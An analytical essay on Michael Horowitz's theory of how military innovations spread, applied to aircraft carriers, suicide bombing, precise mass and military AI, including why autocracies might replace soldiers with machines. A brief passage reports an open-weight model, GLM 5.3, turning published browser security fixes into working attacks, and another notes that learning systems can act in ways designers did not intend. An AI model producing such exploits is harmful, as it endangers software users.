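# Michael Horowitz on regime type, military innovation and the adoption of AI

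## How new ways of fighting spread between militaries

Michael C. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how militaries take up new technology. He was a US deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz asks why some new ways of fighting spread quickly between states while others hardly spread at all, and how this affects the balance of power. In what he calls adoption-capacity theory, he argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends mostly on how much money it costs and how much a military has to reorganize to use it.

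Horowitz has since applied the theory to artificial intelligence, and he has argued separately that autocracies have their own reason to want machines in place of soldiers. Regime type, meaning whether a state is a democracy, an autocracy or a mixture of the two, might affect who wants a new way of fighting, who manages to adopt it, or who gains from it, and its effect on each may differ. The 2010 theory covers adoption and gain. It is not a theory of preferences, as the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of the work points out, and it does not explain why one state wants an innovation more than another does.

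A military innovation, in Horowitz's sense, is a major change in how a military fights and organizes itself, not the invention of a technology. His later article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives an example. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly, and this combination was the innovation. Other armies then reorganized to do the same.

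Diffusion is the spread of a technology or an innovation from one state to others. It often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-tolerant states adopt first, followed by the majority and then the stragglers. A first-mover advantage is the benefit a state gets from adopting first, and it shrinks as others copy faster. Horowitz measures from what he calls the demonstration point, when a first mover's action gives other states a reasonable idea of what the innovation can do, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb.

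### Money and organization

Financial intensity is Horowitz's term for what an innovation costs to adopt. It depends mainly on the unit cost of the hardware, but also on whether the technology has commercial uses, because civilian buyers then pay for much of the development and spread the technology around the world. Armies used railways, but merchants who wanted to ship goods had them built nearly everywhere, so no state could keep a lead in them for long. Stealth technology has no civilian customers, so a state that wants it has to pay the full cost. Innovations with higher financial intensity spread more slowly, and fewer states try to adopt them.

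Organizational capital, which is harder to define, is a military's capacity to change its recruiting, training, promotion and doctrine. Horowitz calls it a "virtual stockpile of change assets". He takes the idea from research on business. Large, successful firms tend to be good at improving what they already do but bad at innovations that require quite different routines, because their expertise and internal careers depend on the old ones. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), which applies the theory to terrorist groups, cites studies of disk-drive and semiconductor-equipment makers as evidence of this pattern. Horowitz expects the same of an army whose generals built their careers commanding tanks.

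Horowitz measures organizational capital in three ways. The first is spending on research and experimentation, which he judges from military budgets. The second is how broadly the organization defines its critical task, or main job, which he judges from internal documents. A military that confuses its goal with one method of reaching it has a narrow critical task and will find change hard. His example is the US Army in Vietnam, whose attachment to overwhelming firepower led it to measure success by body counts and made counterinsurgency harder to learn. The third is the organization's age, which for a state's military he counts from the most recent regime change or defeat in a major war. Older organizations have more layers of decision-making, more people who can block a change, and more people whose standing depends on current arrangements.

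A state adopts an innovation successfully if it has at least the money and the organizational capital that the innovation requires. Horowitz uses the first mover's organizational capital as the standard for how much is required.

The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer sees a risk of circular reasoning here, since one may end up saying that a state had the capacity because it succeeded. To avoid this, Horowitz insists on measuring capacity in the period just before the innovation appears. This addresses the problem for an adopter's capacity but does less to address it for the capacity required, which is still inferred from the single organization that happened to adopt the innovation first. The reviewer also doubts the age measure. An old organization may have lasted because it adapts well, and the three measures omit plainly important factors such as recruits' education.

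### Who gains, and what the others do

States that cannot or will not adopt an innovation can try to counter it with something cheaper, form an alliance against the state that has it, side with that state, or become neutral. Their choice, and who benefits, depend on the combination of money and reorganization the innovation requires. Expensive innovations generally protect states that are already rich, while cheap ones threaten them. When an innovation requires heavy reorganization, the first mover's lead lasts longer, but the leading power can also fall behind because it has the most invested in the old way of fighting.

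In the theory, innovations that are expensive and require major organizational change, such as the aircraft carrier, spread slowly, and few states ever adopt them. Rich states that can also reorganize gain an advantage and keep it for a long time. Most other states counter the innovation, form alliances, or drop out of the competition.

Nuclear weapons are Horowitz's example of an innovation that is expensive but requires little organizational change. Even a crude bomb is enormously powerful, and money is the main barrier to getting one, so rich states gain. In passages quoted at length in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz argues that the bomb widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have built one sided with the United States instead and accepted alliance obligations. He also expects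 the barrier to fall over time as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, and a state can spread the expense over many years. This helps explain how North Korea, which the Yale reviewer raises as a counterexample, got the bomb despite being very poor, it seems because it wanted it badly enough. It does not explain why South Korea gave up its nuclear program, since there the demand for a bomb changed once the United States extended its protection. Horowitz holds that demand may predict which states try to get the bomb but not which succeed, and he presents capacity as a necessary but not sufficient part of the explanation.

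When an innovation costs little but requires a great deal of reorganization, as in Horowitz's example of suicide bombing, wealth does little to help organizations adopt it. It spreads unevenly, because young or flexible organizations adopt it while old ones with a successful record hold back, even though they could easily afford it. Horowitz thinks innovations that upset doctrine and organization can shift the balance of power toward smaller and nimbler actors and make conflict more likely.

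The theory implies that innovations that are cheap and easy to absorb should spread fastest, leave the first mover with little lasting advantage and narrow the gap between strong and weak states. Few states would have a reason to look for an alternative. None of the book's four cases is of this type, so this part of the theory rests on deduction. The remaining case, the battlefleets of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, is intermediate in both cost and difficulty of absorption. The dreadnought, a much more powerful battleship, made older fleets obsolete. This helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large out-of-date fleet to rebuild or abandon.

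### The aircraft carrier

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so, as Horowitz's 2018 article recounts, it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan, rising naval powers with less invested in the battleship, came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. This use of the ship was the military innovation, and Britain lost the advantage it had from inventing the carrier.

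Of these measures, the critical task explains most of the difference. The Royal Navy understood its job as winning battles with battleships, and it was run by admirals who had made their careers in them. Age explains less. By the 1920s the United States had gone well over a century without a change of regime or defeat in a major war, so its navy was not young by Horowitz's measure either. Money also mattered. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, earlier histories attributed the success of American carrier forces in the Second World War largely to the scale of shipbuilding and the quality of late-war aircraft, but later histories moved away from that emphasis. Adoption-capacity theory is consistent with both explanations, since carrier warfare requires both money and reorganization.

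Carriers were hard to copy even after everyone could see what they were for. A navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft from it, and coordinate both with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to build real competence. Most other states never tried, and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers, sided with the United States, or gave up competing at sea.

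How well the case supports the theory depends partly on what counts as adoption. The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer complains that Horowitz requires something close to a full American carrier group, so France, which operates the somewhat smaller *Charles de Gaulle*, doesn't qualify. If adoption were a matter of degree, France would count as a near success and the carrier would look less exclusive. It would still be true that a rich navy that had the invention misjudged its use, but there would be no clear division between adopters and everyone else.

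### The dispute over suicide bombing

Suicide bombing is the only one of the four cases with enough actors for a statistical test, and it has also drawn the most detailed challenge to the theory. The hardware is very cheap, with Horowitz citing a figure of $150 for a bomb, but he thinks the organizational demands hold groups back. A group has to recruit people willing to kill themselves, train them differently because they don't need to evade capture, and accept the loss of its own members. The Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, judged its operations partly by whether its volunteers came back safely, and it never adopted the tactic. Al Qaeda had no established way of operating to unlearn, and it sent people to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998.

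For his statistical test, Horowitz started with 823 terrorist groups and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. In its first five years, a religiously motivated group had a 50 to 60 percent probability of adopting suicide attacks. That probability fell to 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For other groups it never rose above 7.5 percent, and the effect of age was not statistically significant. Horowitz sees religion as a network through which know-how spreads, since such tactics are hard to learn without a teacher.

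The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), reworked the analysis and concluded that the case does not support the theory. They argue that age is a poor measure of a group's flexibility and that size is a better one, because the research on disruptive innovation that Horowitz draws on is about large firms, not old ones. When they sorted groups into four size bands, larger groups were no less likely to adopt, and in some versions of the test they were more likely. They also object that Horowitz calculates age by subtracting the founding year from 2006, even if the group no longer existed by then. A group active only in 1983 therefore counts as 23 years old.

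Horowitz replied in January 2015. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, quote him as saying that they had misunderstood the theory, that it rests on a wider body of management research than the work on large firms, and that there is "no theoretical reason" to expect size to matter. He also said their size bands were too coarse, since a single band ran from 100 members to 1,000. On age, he restated the core prediction that groups founded before 1981, when the tactic had not yet been used, should be less likely to adopt it than groups founded later. He offered a new measure of age and repeated the analysis without the groups that had disappeared before 1987.

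The argument about size is hard to settle. Gilli and Gilli found a footnote in Horowitz's article where he allows that size may work against adoption and regrets the lack of data, so he cannot easily call it irrelevant. But their measure is crude, so their null result does not show much. The objection about dates seems to me stronger, and the reply does not resolve it. Eighteen of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but we can't determine from their founding dates whether they took up suicide bombing because they were young and flexible or because they formed when the tactic was famous and wanted to use it from the start.

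A related problem is that Horowitz assumes suicide attacks are effective enough to interest all terrorist groups, which makes a group that did not adopt them look unable to do so. Gilli and Gilli added a measure of incentive, how heavily mechanized the enemy's army was, reasoning that groups turn to suicide attacks when ordinary attacks cannot get through. With this measure included, the theory's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that tanks have little to do with the usual targets, which are stationary, or with attacks on Israeli buses, and that the data stop in 2001. These are fair criticisms of the measure, but a failure to adopt is still evidence of incapacity only if the group wanted to adopt.

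Gilli and Gilli do not reject the whole theory. They call the book a cornerstone of the field, and in separate work they found that organizational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare. Their criticism weakens one case, but the book's statistical analysis relied on that case, which was also meant to show that organization matters when money does not.

### Where regime type comes in

Adoption-capacity theory has two causes, financial intensity and organizational capital, and regime type is not one of them. To predict what a particular state will do, Horowitz also considers the state's goals, what it knows about the innovation, its geography and threats, and its domestic politics. Regime type would belong under domestic politics. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies suggests treating these further conditions as control variables. In his closing pages, as quoted in Strategic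 Studies Quarterly, Horowitz lists domestic politics, strategic competition and international norms among the "relevant factors", but claims that his own theory gives a more complete picture.

Regime change also matters, because Horowitz counts a military's age from the last one. A revolution therefore makes the military young again, which should raise its organizational capital. The effect is the same whether a democracy replaces an autocracy or the reverse.

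The theory implies that a democracy and an autocracy with equal money and equal organizational capital should benefit equally from a military innovation. The history of the aircraft carrier fits this, though four navies are limited evidence. The United States and imperial Japan succeeded with carriers while Britain and the Soviet Union did not, so one democracy succeeded and another failed. But the prediction depends heavily on organizational capital being equal, and Horowitz measures it without asking whether some kinds of government tend to produce less of it. If autocrats who fear their own officers keep their armies rigid to prevent coups, regime type could matter a great deal without appearing in the theory as a cause.

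## What the theory predicts for artificial intelligence

Adoption-capacity theory deals with innovations that at least one military has already used, and in 2018 Horowitz thought AI had not reached that point. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he describes AI as an enabling technology, which is a general-purpose technology that improves many others and is not itself a weapon, like electricity or the combustion engine. AI can steer a vehicle, sort images, or help commanders coordinate a battle. Any of these uses could lead to a military innovation if armed forces reorganized around it, but Horowitz thought none had yet done so. He thought military AI was at an earlier stage than the tank was when first used in the First World War.

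Horowitz had to adapt the theory because AI was not yet a finished innovation, so it had no demonstration point and no first mover whose organizational capital could serve as the standard. He instead asks what AI systems will probably cost to create, whether civilian buyers want the same systems, and how much their best uses would disrupt a military's critical task and the standing of its senior officers. He considers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, because he expected these to matter most to militaries over the following two decades.

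### The cost of making and copying AI

A state has to pay for new hardware with each aircraft carrier, whereas most of the hardware cost of AI comes at the start. Training, in which a system learns from data, takes a great deal of computing power, and more complex systems need more. The trained model is software, which is easy to copy and needs far less computing power to run. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely, which would look the same from the outside if an algorithm flew it.

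Financial intensity can therefore be high for the state that creates a system and low for the state that copies it. If computing power becomes cheap, countries with advanced technology companies will catch up quickly. If it stays too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread mainly through trade, agreements between governments and espionage, and innovators will keep their lead longer.

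Financial intensity also depends on commercial demand, and Horowitz sets out two scenarios. In one, military AI is closely related to commercial AI. Identifying objects in drone video, for instance, is much like tagging vacation photos. Companies around the world then have a reason to develop the technology, and governments can draw on their work. Leads don't last long, and the gap narrows between the United States and China, as well as between other states. Horowitz compares this to the late 19th-century competition over steel and chemicals, which involved many countries, unlike the two-country space race. If no state can stay ahead in quality, states may try to win by having more machines, and much of their success will depend on how well they organize them.

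In the other scenario, the most important military uses have no close civilian counterpart. Horowitz's main candidate is battle management, in which algorithms coordinate a large operation at machine speed. Such systems may depend on classified components and must withstand jamming and hacking. Most countries could not copy them quickly, so competition would mainly be among powers such as the United States, China and Russia. Their relative positions could still change a great deal. If China's military developed battle-management algorithms sooner than the United States, or was more willing to use them, it might shift the balance of power in Asia and the Pacific.

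Horowitz does not choose between the scenarios, but he thinks even specialized military AI may be easier to copy than stealth technology, which he regards as an outlier. He expects competitive pressure in both cases, since states will either fear a lasting disadvantage or feel they have to keep improving just to stay level. A rival's progress in AI is harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so each state may assume the worst.

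### Project Maven and the X-47B

In the theory, how hard AI is for a military to adopt organizationally depends on what the military does with it. Project Maven was a US military program to automate the analysis of drone video. Horowitz considers it easy to adopt because it sped up a job the military already did, without threatening any high-status occupation or changing how the armed services operated.

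The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. Instead of funding an armed, stealthy drone based on it, the U.S. Navy chose the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft in the air, including the piloted F-35. Horowitz attributes the failure to fund the X-47B to bureaucratic resistance. An armed drone would have competed with pilots for their main job, while a tanker helps them do it. The Royal Navy had similarly treated the carrier as a helper for the battleship.

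The contrast illustrates the theory but doesn't test it well, because Horowitz chose both examples knowing how they had turned out and does not examine whether cost or technical risk could also explain the Navy's decision. Still, his argument usefully predicts that militaries will adopt AI readily where it improves existing work and slowly where it changes which jobs lead to promotion.

According to the theory, battle management should be especially hard to adopt because militaries would need new specialties and would have to promote people who understand both operations and algorithms. The use of AI most likely to give a lasting lead therefore also demands a great deal of reorganization. Battle management resembles the aircraft carrier in this respect, while image recognition is closer to the cheap, easily absorbed innovations that should spread fastest.

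### National power in AI

Horowitz took a wider view in a July 2018 paper with Elsa Kania, Gregory Allen and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists six possible elements of national power in AI:

- large quantities of the right kind of data
- people able to build AI systems
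- computing resources
- organizations with the incentives and structure to adopt AI
- cooperation between government and private companies
- willingness to act, which regulation to protect privacy or other values may limit

Computing resources correspond roughly to financial intensity, and the fourth element is close to organizational capital. Willingness to act goes beyond the original theory because it concerns what a government wants to do as well as what it can do.

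Horowitz and his coauthors say China has a "significant edge" in public-private integration because of its policy of joining civilian and military development, but they offer little evidence that this policy had yet produced better military AI. They also think state control of the internet helps China collect data systematically, but they note that data is useful only for the right task. A huge collection of cell phone data, for example, would not help train a system to recognize objects in satellite photographs.

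They expect the largest relative gains to go to countries such as Israel and Singapore, which have plenty of capital but small populations and can buy machines to replace scarce labor. In the 2018 article Horowitz makes a similar point about Australia, Canada and many European countries, where militaries often struggle to recruit. A shortage of people gives any type of government a reason to want military AI.

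The paper's three country cases also don't divide neatly by regime type. In China, private companies such as Baidu led AI development at first, and the government made it a national priority only later. AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol helped persuade Chinese leaders, including military ones, that they risked falling behind. In 2017 the government aimed to build an AI industry worth about $150 billion by 2030, and it gave leading companies responsibility for particular fields. The Chinese military hoped to use AI in planning and command to leap ahead of the United States.

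Russia, also an autocracy, had a much weaker commercial base. CNAS estimated AI investment in Russia at about $12.5 million, led by the defense ministry and arms industry. Russian firms were nevertheless developing armed robots and missiles that would use AI. India, a democracy, had many engineers and a growing number of start-ups, but too few AI specialists and too little data and funding. Its start-ups raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017. India's defense ministry set up a task force on military AI only in February 2018.

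The CNAS paper never argues that autocracies have a special reason to replace soldiers with machines. It comes closest when it quotes Viktor Bondarev, a Russian legislator and former air force commander, who said that AI could someday replace a soldier or a pilot, but it doesn't connect his remark to distrust of soldiers. Its discussion of regime type concerns data, regulation and national planning, all of which affect a state's ability to adopt AI. Horowitz's other 2018 article touches only briefly on the motives of autocracies.

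### The forecasts against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The hardware needed to build the best AI has become highly concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. One of Huawei's main AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026.

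The figure for China is lower when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. This excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. Even so, the gap with the United States is very large.

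If only hardware mattered, this would favor Horowitz's scenario of long leads for a few powers, but trained models have spread quickly, as he thought software might. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions, which developers can't easily prepare a model for. TIME reported that Chinese language models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months.

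Some of the capabilities that spread this way have obvious security uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which turned security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A government can do this kind of work without a giant data center, but it needs one to run advanced models on very large numbers of tasks at once, so computing power still gives an advantage after training is over. A lag of some months on a general test also doesn't show how far apart two militaries are, since one may have access to a good model and make little use of it.

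Horowitz's focus on narrow AI has held up less well, because general models now do many of the jobs he expected separate systems to do. In 2018 he cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a system that could write a best-selling book by 2049. In a late 2025 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, he described uses for tools such as ChatGPT in logistics, supply chains and procurement paperwork, along with AI that helps commanders combine information from many sensors.

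This change makes the two scenarios harder to separate. Horowitz asked whether each military use had a commercial counterpart, but a general model built for businesses can also help with planning and analysis in a military headquarters. Battle management still requires secret data, protection against attack and connections to weapons, so commercial models don't remove every barrier. The result so far is a mix of the two scenarios. Private companies build the technology, a few countries have most of the hardware, and other developers match the leading models within months. Horowitz had allowed for part of this when he warned that high computing costs could help the rich get richer.

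### Precise mass

The spread of cheap drones and missiles is a more direct battlefield test. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, use "precise mass" to mean large numbers of comparatively cheap uncrewed systems that can hit targets accurately. For decades states had to choose between accuracy and quantity, and the United States chose accuracy.

Precision strike was hard to copy for reasons that fit adoption-capacity theory. A military needed sensors to find targets, guided weapons to destroy them, and aircraft or ships to carry the weapons. Most of these were expensive, and using them together took skilled people and new doctrine. Horowitz and Schwartz compared countries' capabilities in eight technologies, including satellites, submarines and guided munitions, and found that the United States had held a strong lead since at least the late 1980s. Their statistical analysis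 suggests that this lead discouraged some countries from trying to match it. Iran, for example, looked for cheaper ways to threaten American forces.

Commercial manufacturing, satellite services, better autonomy and wider knowledge of guidance systems have since lowered these barriers. By late 2024 Ukraine could produce four million drones a year, although its economic output per person ranked about 135th in the world. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, attacked shipping in the Red Sea with Iranian drones and their own versions of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Horowitz said the US Navy was firing $2 million missiles at systems costing $20,000 to $50,000.

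The spread of cheap precision weapons fits what Horowitz expected when commercial technology drives military capability. It also gives the theory a possible example of an innovation that is cheap and easy to absorb, which his 2010 book lacked. It is weaker evidence about AI, since Horowitz points out that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon, and much of the change comes from cheap parts and guidance methods that are about fifty years old.

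The United States can afford precise mass but has had difficulty adopting it. In *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, Horowitz (2026) argues that the main barrier is organizational, because the Navy prefers large ships and established ways of buying them. The Navy wanted the option of putting sailors aboard a large uncrewed ship it was planning, so the ship needed beds, kitchens and heating, which helped push the price of the first one to $500 million. The *Defiant*, a test ship that the Pentagon's research agency designed without room for a crew, cost about $25 million before weapons and mission equipment. The *Defiant* is also smaller, so the crew requirement does not account for the whole difference. Still, the case shows how an organization's habits can raise the financial cost of an innovation.

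The contrast between the Houthis and the US Navy also exposes a difficulty in the theory. Horowitz treats the need for reorganization mainly as a property of the innovation, but how much change the same weapons require also depends on the organization adopting them. The Navy had a fleet of large warships to defend in budget disputes, and the Houthis did not. The United States has begun to adapt, and in its 2026 war with Iran it used an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136. Horowitz worked on the Pentagon's drone programs and wants more money for them, so he writes about the Navy's resistance partly as an advocate.

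### Whether the first state to reach AGI would win

Some AI developers and US politicians expect a decisive advantage for the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human cognition. Such a system might improve itself, quickly surpass human ability and let its owner shut out competitors. In 2018, Horowitz doubted that any country would get so far ahead. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), he and the researcher Lauren Kahn argue that competition in AI will be more like a marathon than a sprint.

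Horowitz and Kahn give two main reasons. Researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI, so a race to it has no clear finish line. And general-purpose technologies have usually taken decades of work by many people and companies to transform economies. The German engineer Nikolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage came from its production methods. Horowitz and Kahn want the US government to train its employees to use AI, modernize its data systems and buy practical applications. They think China puts more emphasis on adoption, with a plan for widespread use of AI across industries by 2027, and may already be ahead in using robots.

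Part of their case rests on the weaknesses of AI in 2025, such as shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory, and the work of GLM 5.3 on browser attacks suggests that this part quickly became outdated. Their historical argument does not depend on those weaknesses, and the short lag between closed and open models supports them. But electricity and the combustion engine could not do research on their own successors. If AI speeds up its own development enough, a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing, and the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide. A state would still have to put its systems to use, though it might have much more help.

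The political scientist Jeffrey Ding shares Horowitz's view that adoption matters more than invention, but he studies adoption across the whole economy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* uses past industrial revolutions to argue that countries rise when they spread a general-purpose technology widely and so raise productivity over decades. According to an account of the book from his university's Elliott School, also titled *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he asks why some states adapted new technologies at scale more successfully than others, and pays less attention to who introduced them first. He gives the most weight to institutions that teach engineering skills to large numbers of people. For AI, he told the Asia Experts Forum in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, this could mean training through community colleges and skill certificates as well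 as the usual routes.

Horowitz accepts that economic strength supports military power in the long run, but his theory is mainly about whether a military can reorganize. A country's businesses and its military need not both adopt AI. American businesses could use AI widely while the Navy kept buying the same kinds of ships, or a military could adopt AI well in a country whose economy made little use of it. Ding's theory would then predict a slow change in the resources available for war, while Horowitz's would predict a quicker change in fighting ability.

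Horowitz and Kahn also differ from Ding on China. They see its push for rapid adoption as a reason for American concern, while Ding thinks the United States is better placed to develop the skills that AI requires. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, the interviewer summarizes Ding's view that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. Horowitz and Kahn emphasize government targets and the use of robots in factories, but these don't settle the matter, because Ding's claim is about how widely AI spreads to ordinary firms across the economy.

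## Why autocracies might want to replace soldiers with machines

Horowitz's argument about autocracies is about what a ruler wants, whereas adoption-capacity theory is about what a military can do with an innovation. He first made the argument in a few sentences of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, where he wrote that nearly every type of government has a reason to develop military AI. Democracies can use it to keep their soldiers out of danger and make war less of a burden on the population. Autocracies don't trust their people, so they would like to hand some military decisions to algorithms and rely less on humans to fight. He gave a fuller version in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article mostly about nuclear weapons.

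### From distrust to robotic units

The argument starts from an autocrat's fear that the soldiers who defend him could also overthrow him. Horowitz treats distrust of the population, and often of the army, as part of what an autocracy is. In a 2026 podcast interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he said that if these governments trusted their people, they would be different kinds of governments.

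Rulers respond with coup-proofing, which means organizing the military to make it harder for it to overthrow them, often in ways that make it worse at fighting. They promote officers for loyalty instead of merit, choose strategies partly to keep any commander from becoming too powerful, and often maintain several armed forces that can check each other. Autocrats also tend to depend on a smaller group of supporters than democratic leaders do, and may find reliable soldiers only in the most loyal parts of the population.

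Machines seem to offer autocrats a way to reduce the risk that their own forces will turn on them. Horowitz gives the example of a fighter squadron. To use one today, a ruler has to put pilots in armed aircraft, which they could in theory turn on the regime. If the pilots fly the aircraft remotely, or algorithms fly them, the regime can keep the remaining operators in a central command post that it controls, where a few loyalists could run a large robotic force.

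Even without AI, remote control moves the pilot from the cockpit to a building that the ruler's guards can surround. AI reduces the number of people needed, because one operator can supervise many aircraft that fly themselves. But it also hands some decisions to software, and Horowitz expects rulers who like to centralize force to be wary of that at first. He thinks their distrust of people could eventually outweigh this reluctance and lead them to "an ever-larger embrace of AI". He doesn't say when this would happen or what would cause it, so his argument fits both cautious and eager autocracies.

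The starting premise is also too broad. Horowitz allows that the pattern is not universal, and the argument depends on fear of a coup, which varies among autocracies. An elected government in a country with a history of coups could have the same fear.

China is a difficult case. Horowitz notes that Leninist regimes, in which a single party controls the state and the army, tend not to set rival forces against each other. He infers that they are even more prone to centralizing control through AI. But a regime that manages without rival forces may also fear its army less, and so have less reason to replace it. In the interview, Horowitz pointed to Xi Jinping's consolidation of power over China's military as a sign of distrust. He may well be right, but Xi was able to consolidate that power without replacing soldiers with robots.

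### The people behind the machines

Unmanned weapons still need many people. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, cite a journalist's figure of up to 170 personnel for a single Predator or Reaper drone, including those who launch and repair it and handle its images. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that militaries would need trained staff to check that AI systems were reliable. A ruler who gets rid of pilots may therefore come to depend on engineers, operators and maintainers.

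The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay go further, arguing in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an AI may predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. Good data and clear judgment complement prediction, so they should become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier.

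War often provides neither plentiful data nor clear goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect automation to work best in logistics and administration, where both are present, and worst in strategy and command. Intelligence and planning involve plenty of data but difficult judgments, so people and machines have to work together. If the goal is clear but the data are poor, a machine may attack the wrong people.

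Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect even junior soldiers to need more judgment. Soldiers will have to recognize when a prediction rests on bad data, decide whether acting on a prediction serves the war's political purpose, and sometimes reprogram a system in the field. This would be a problem for an autocrat, whose army would depend on large numbers of educated people thinking for themselves.

The best reply, from the same essay, is that one decision can cover many cases if commanders can specify in advance what a machine should do in each situation. This encourages them to concentrate authority at the top. Such control works better for guarding a strip of border or striking fixed coordinates than for fighting a mobile enemy among civilians. Some autocrats may also tolerate mistakes that a democratic government would not, which would let them automate more.

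The technology has also changed since 2020. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about systems that make statistical predictions, but general models can now do much of the programming they expected soldiers to do. Judgment is harder to hand over because someone still has to decide what the force is for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) still holds that nobody can rely on AI for judgment, and adds that adequate data are often unavailable, partly because adversaries corrupt them. A robotic force may eventually need far fewer people, but the ruler will have to trust those who remain.

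Horowitz's argument can still hold, because it only requires the remaining people to be fewer and easier to watch. A mechanic can't fly a jet to the capital and bomb the palace, but an operator with a hundred drones controls much more force than a single pilot, and a programmer with access to shared software might disable the whole fleet. Keeping rival armed forces protects a ruler against this sort of betrayal, but Horowitz acknowledges that centralizing control through AI conflicts with this practice. Anyone who seized the command post could then control the army. The ruler would exchange many small risks for a few large ones, which makes sense only if he can vet a small group much better than a large one.

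The machines might not always obey either. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that attackers can hack automated systems and that systems that learn can behave in ways their designers did not intend.

### Whether a coup-proofed army can change

Horowitz supports the claim that coup-proofing weakens armies by citing several works, including the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015), a book about the battlefield effectiveness of authoritarian regimes. A ruler with a weak army has more to gain from machines, which helps explain why he would want them. But the army's weakness is also a reason to doubt that he could use them well.

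A ruler who coup-proofs his army promotes officers for loyalty, which probably lowers the army's organizational capital. To run AI battle management, he would have to promote specialists who would be hard to replace and who could become an internal power center, which coup-proofing is supposed to prevent. The rulers with the strongest reason to want machines may therefore be the least able to reorganize their armies to use them.

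Goldfarb and Lindsay note that China may be deploying a great deal of AI-enabled weaponry, but they question whether its military has the technical skill, flexibility and experience to make the weapons work in war. Lindsay (2023) argues more generally that commercial AI succeeds because of favorable institutions that may be missing in war. Every military faces this problem, but it is probably worse where officers are afraid to report bad news, because the data would also be less reliable.

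An autocrat could get around much of this by leaving the old army alone and building a new force beside it. Rulers who coup-proof their regimes are used to creating parallel forces, and a new drone corps would have no fighter pilots with careers to protect. The ruler could also fill it with loyalists from the start.

This would work best for jobs the new force could do alone, such as launching drones at fixed targets or putting down an uprising. In a war against a strong state, the force would have to share information and authority with the regular army. A ruler who has kept his forces apart so they can't combine against him would find that difficult. Even a rigid army might manage the less disruptive uses of AI, such as analyzing drone video.

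### Nuclear command

In a 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues applied the idea of centralization to nuclear weapons. They suggested that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control. They thought this might especially attract a regime that feared a coup or other interference from its military elite.

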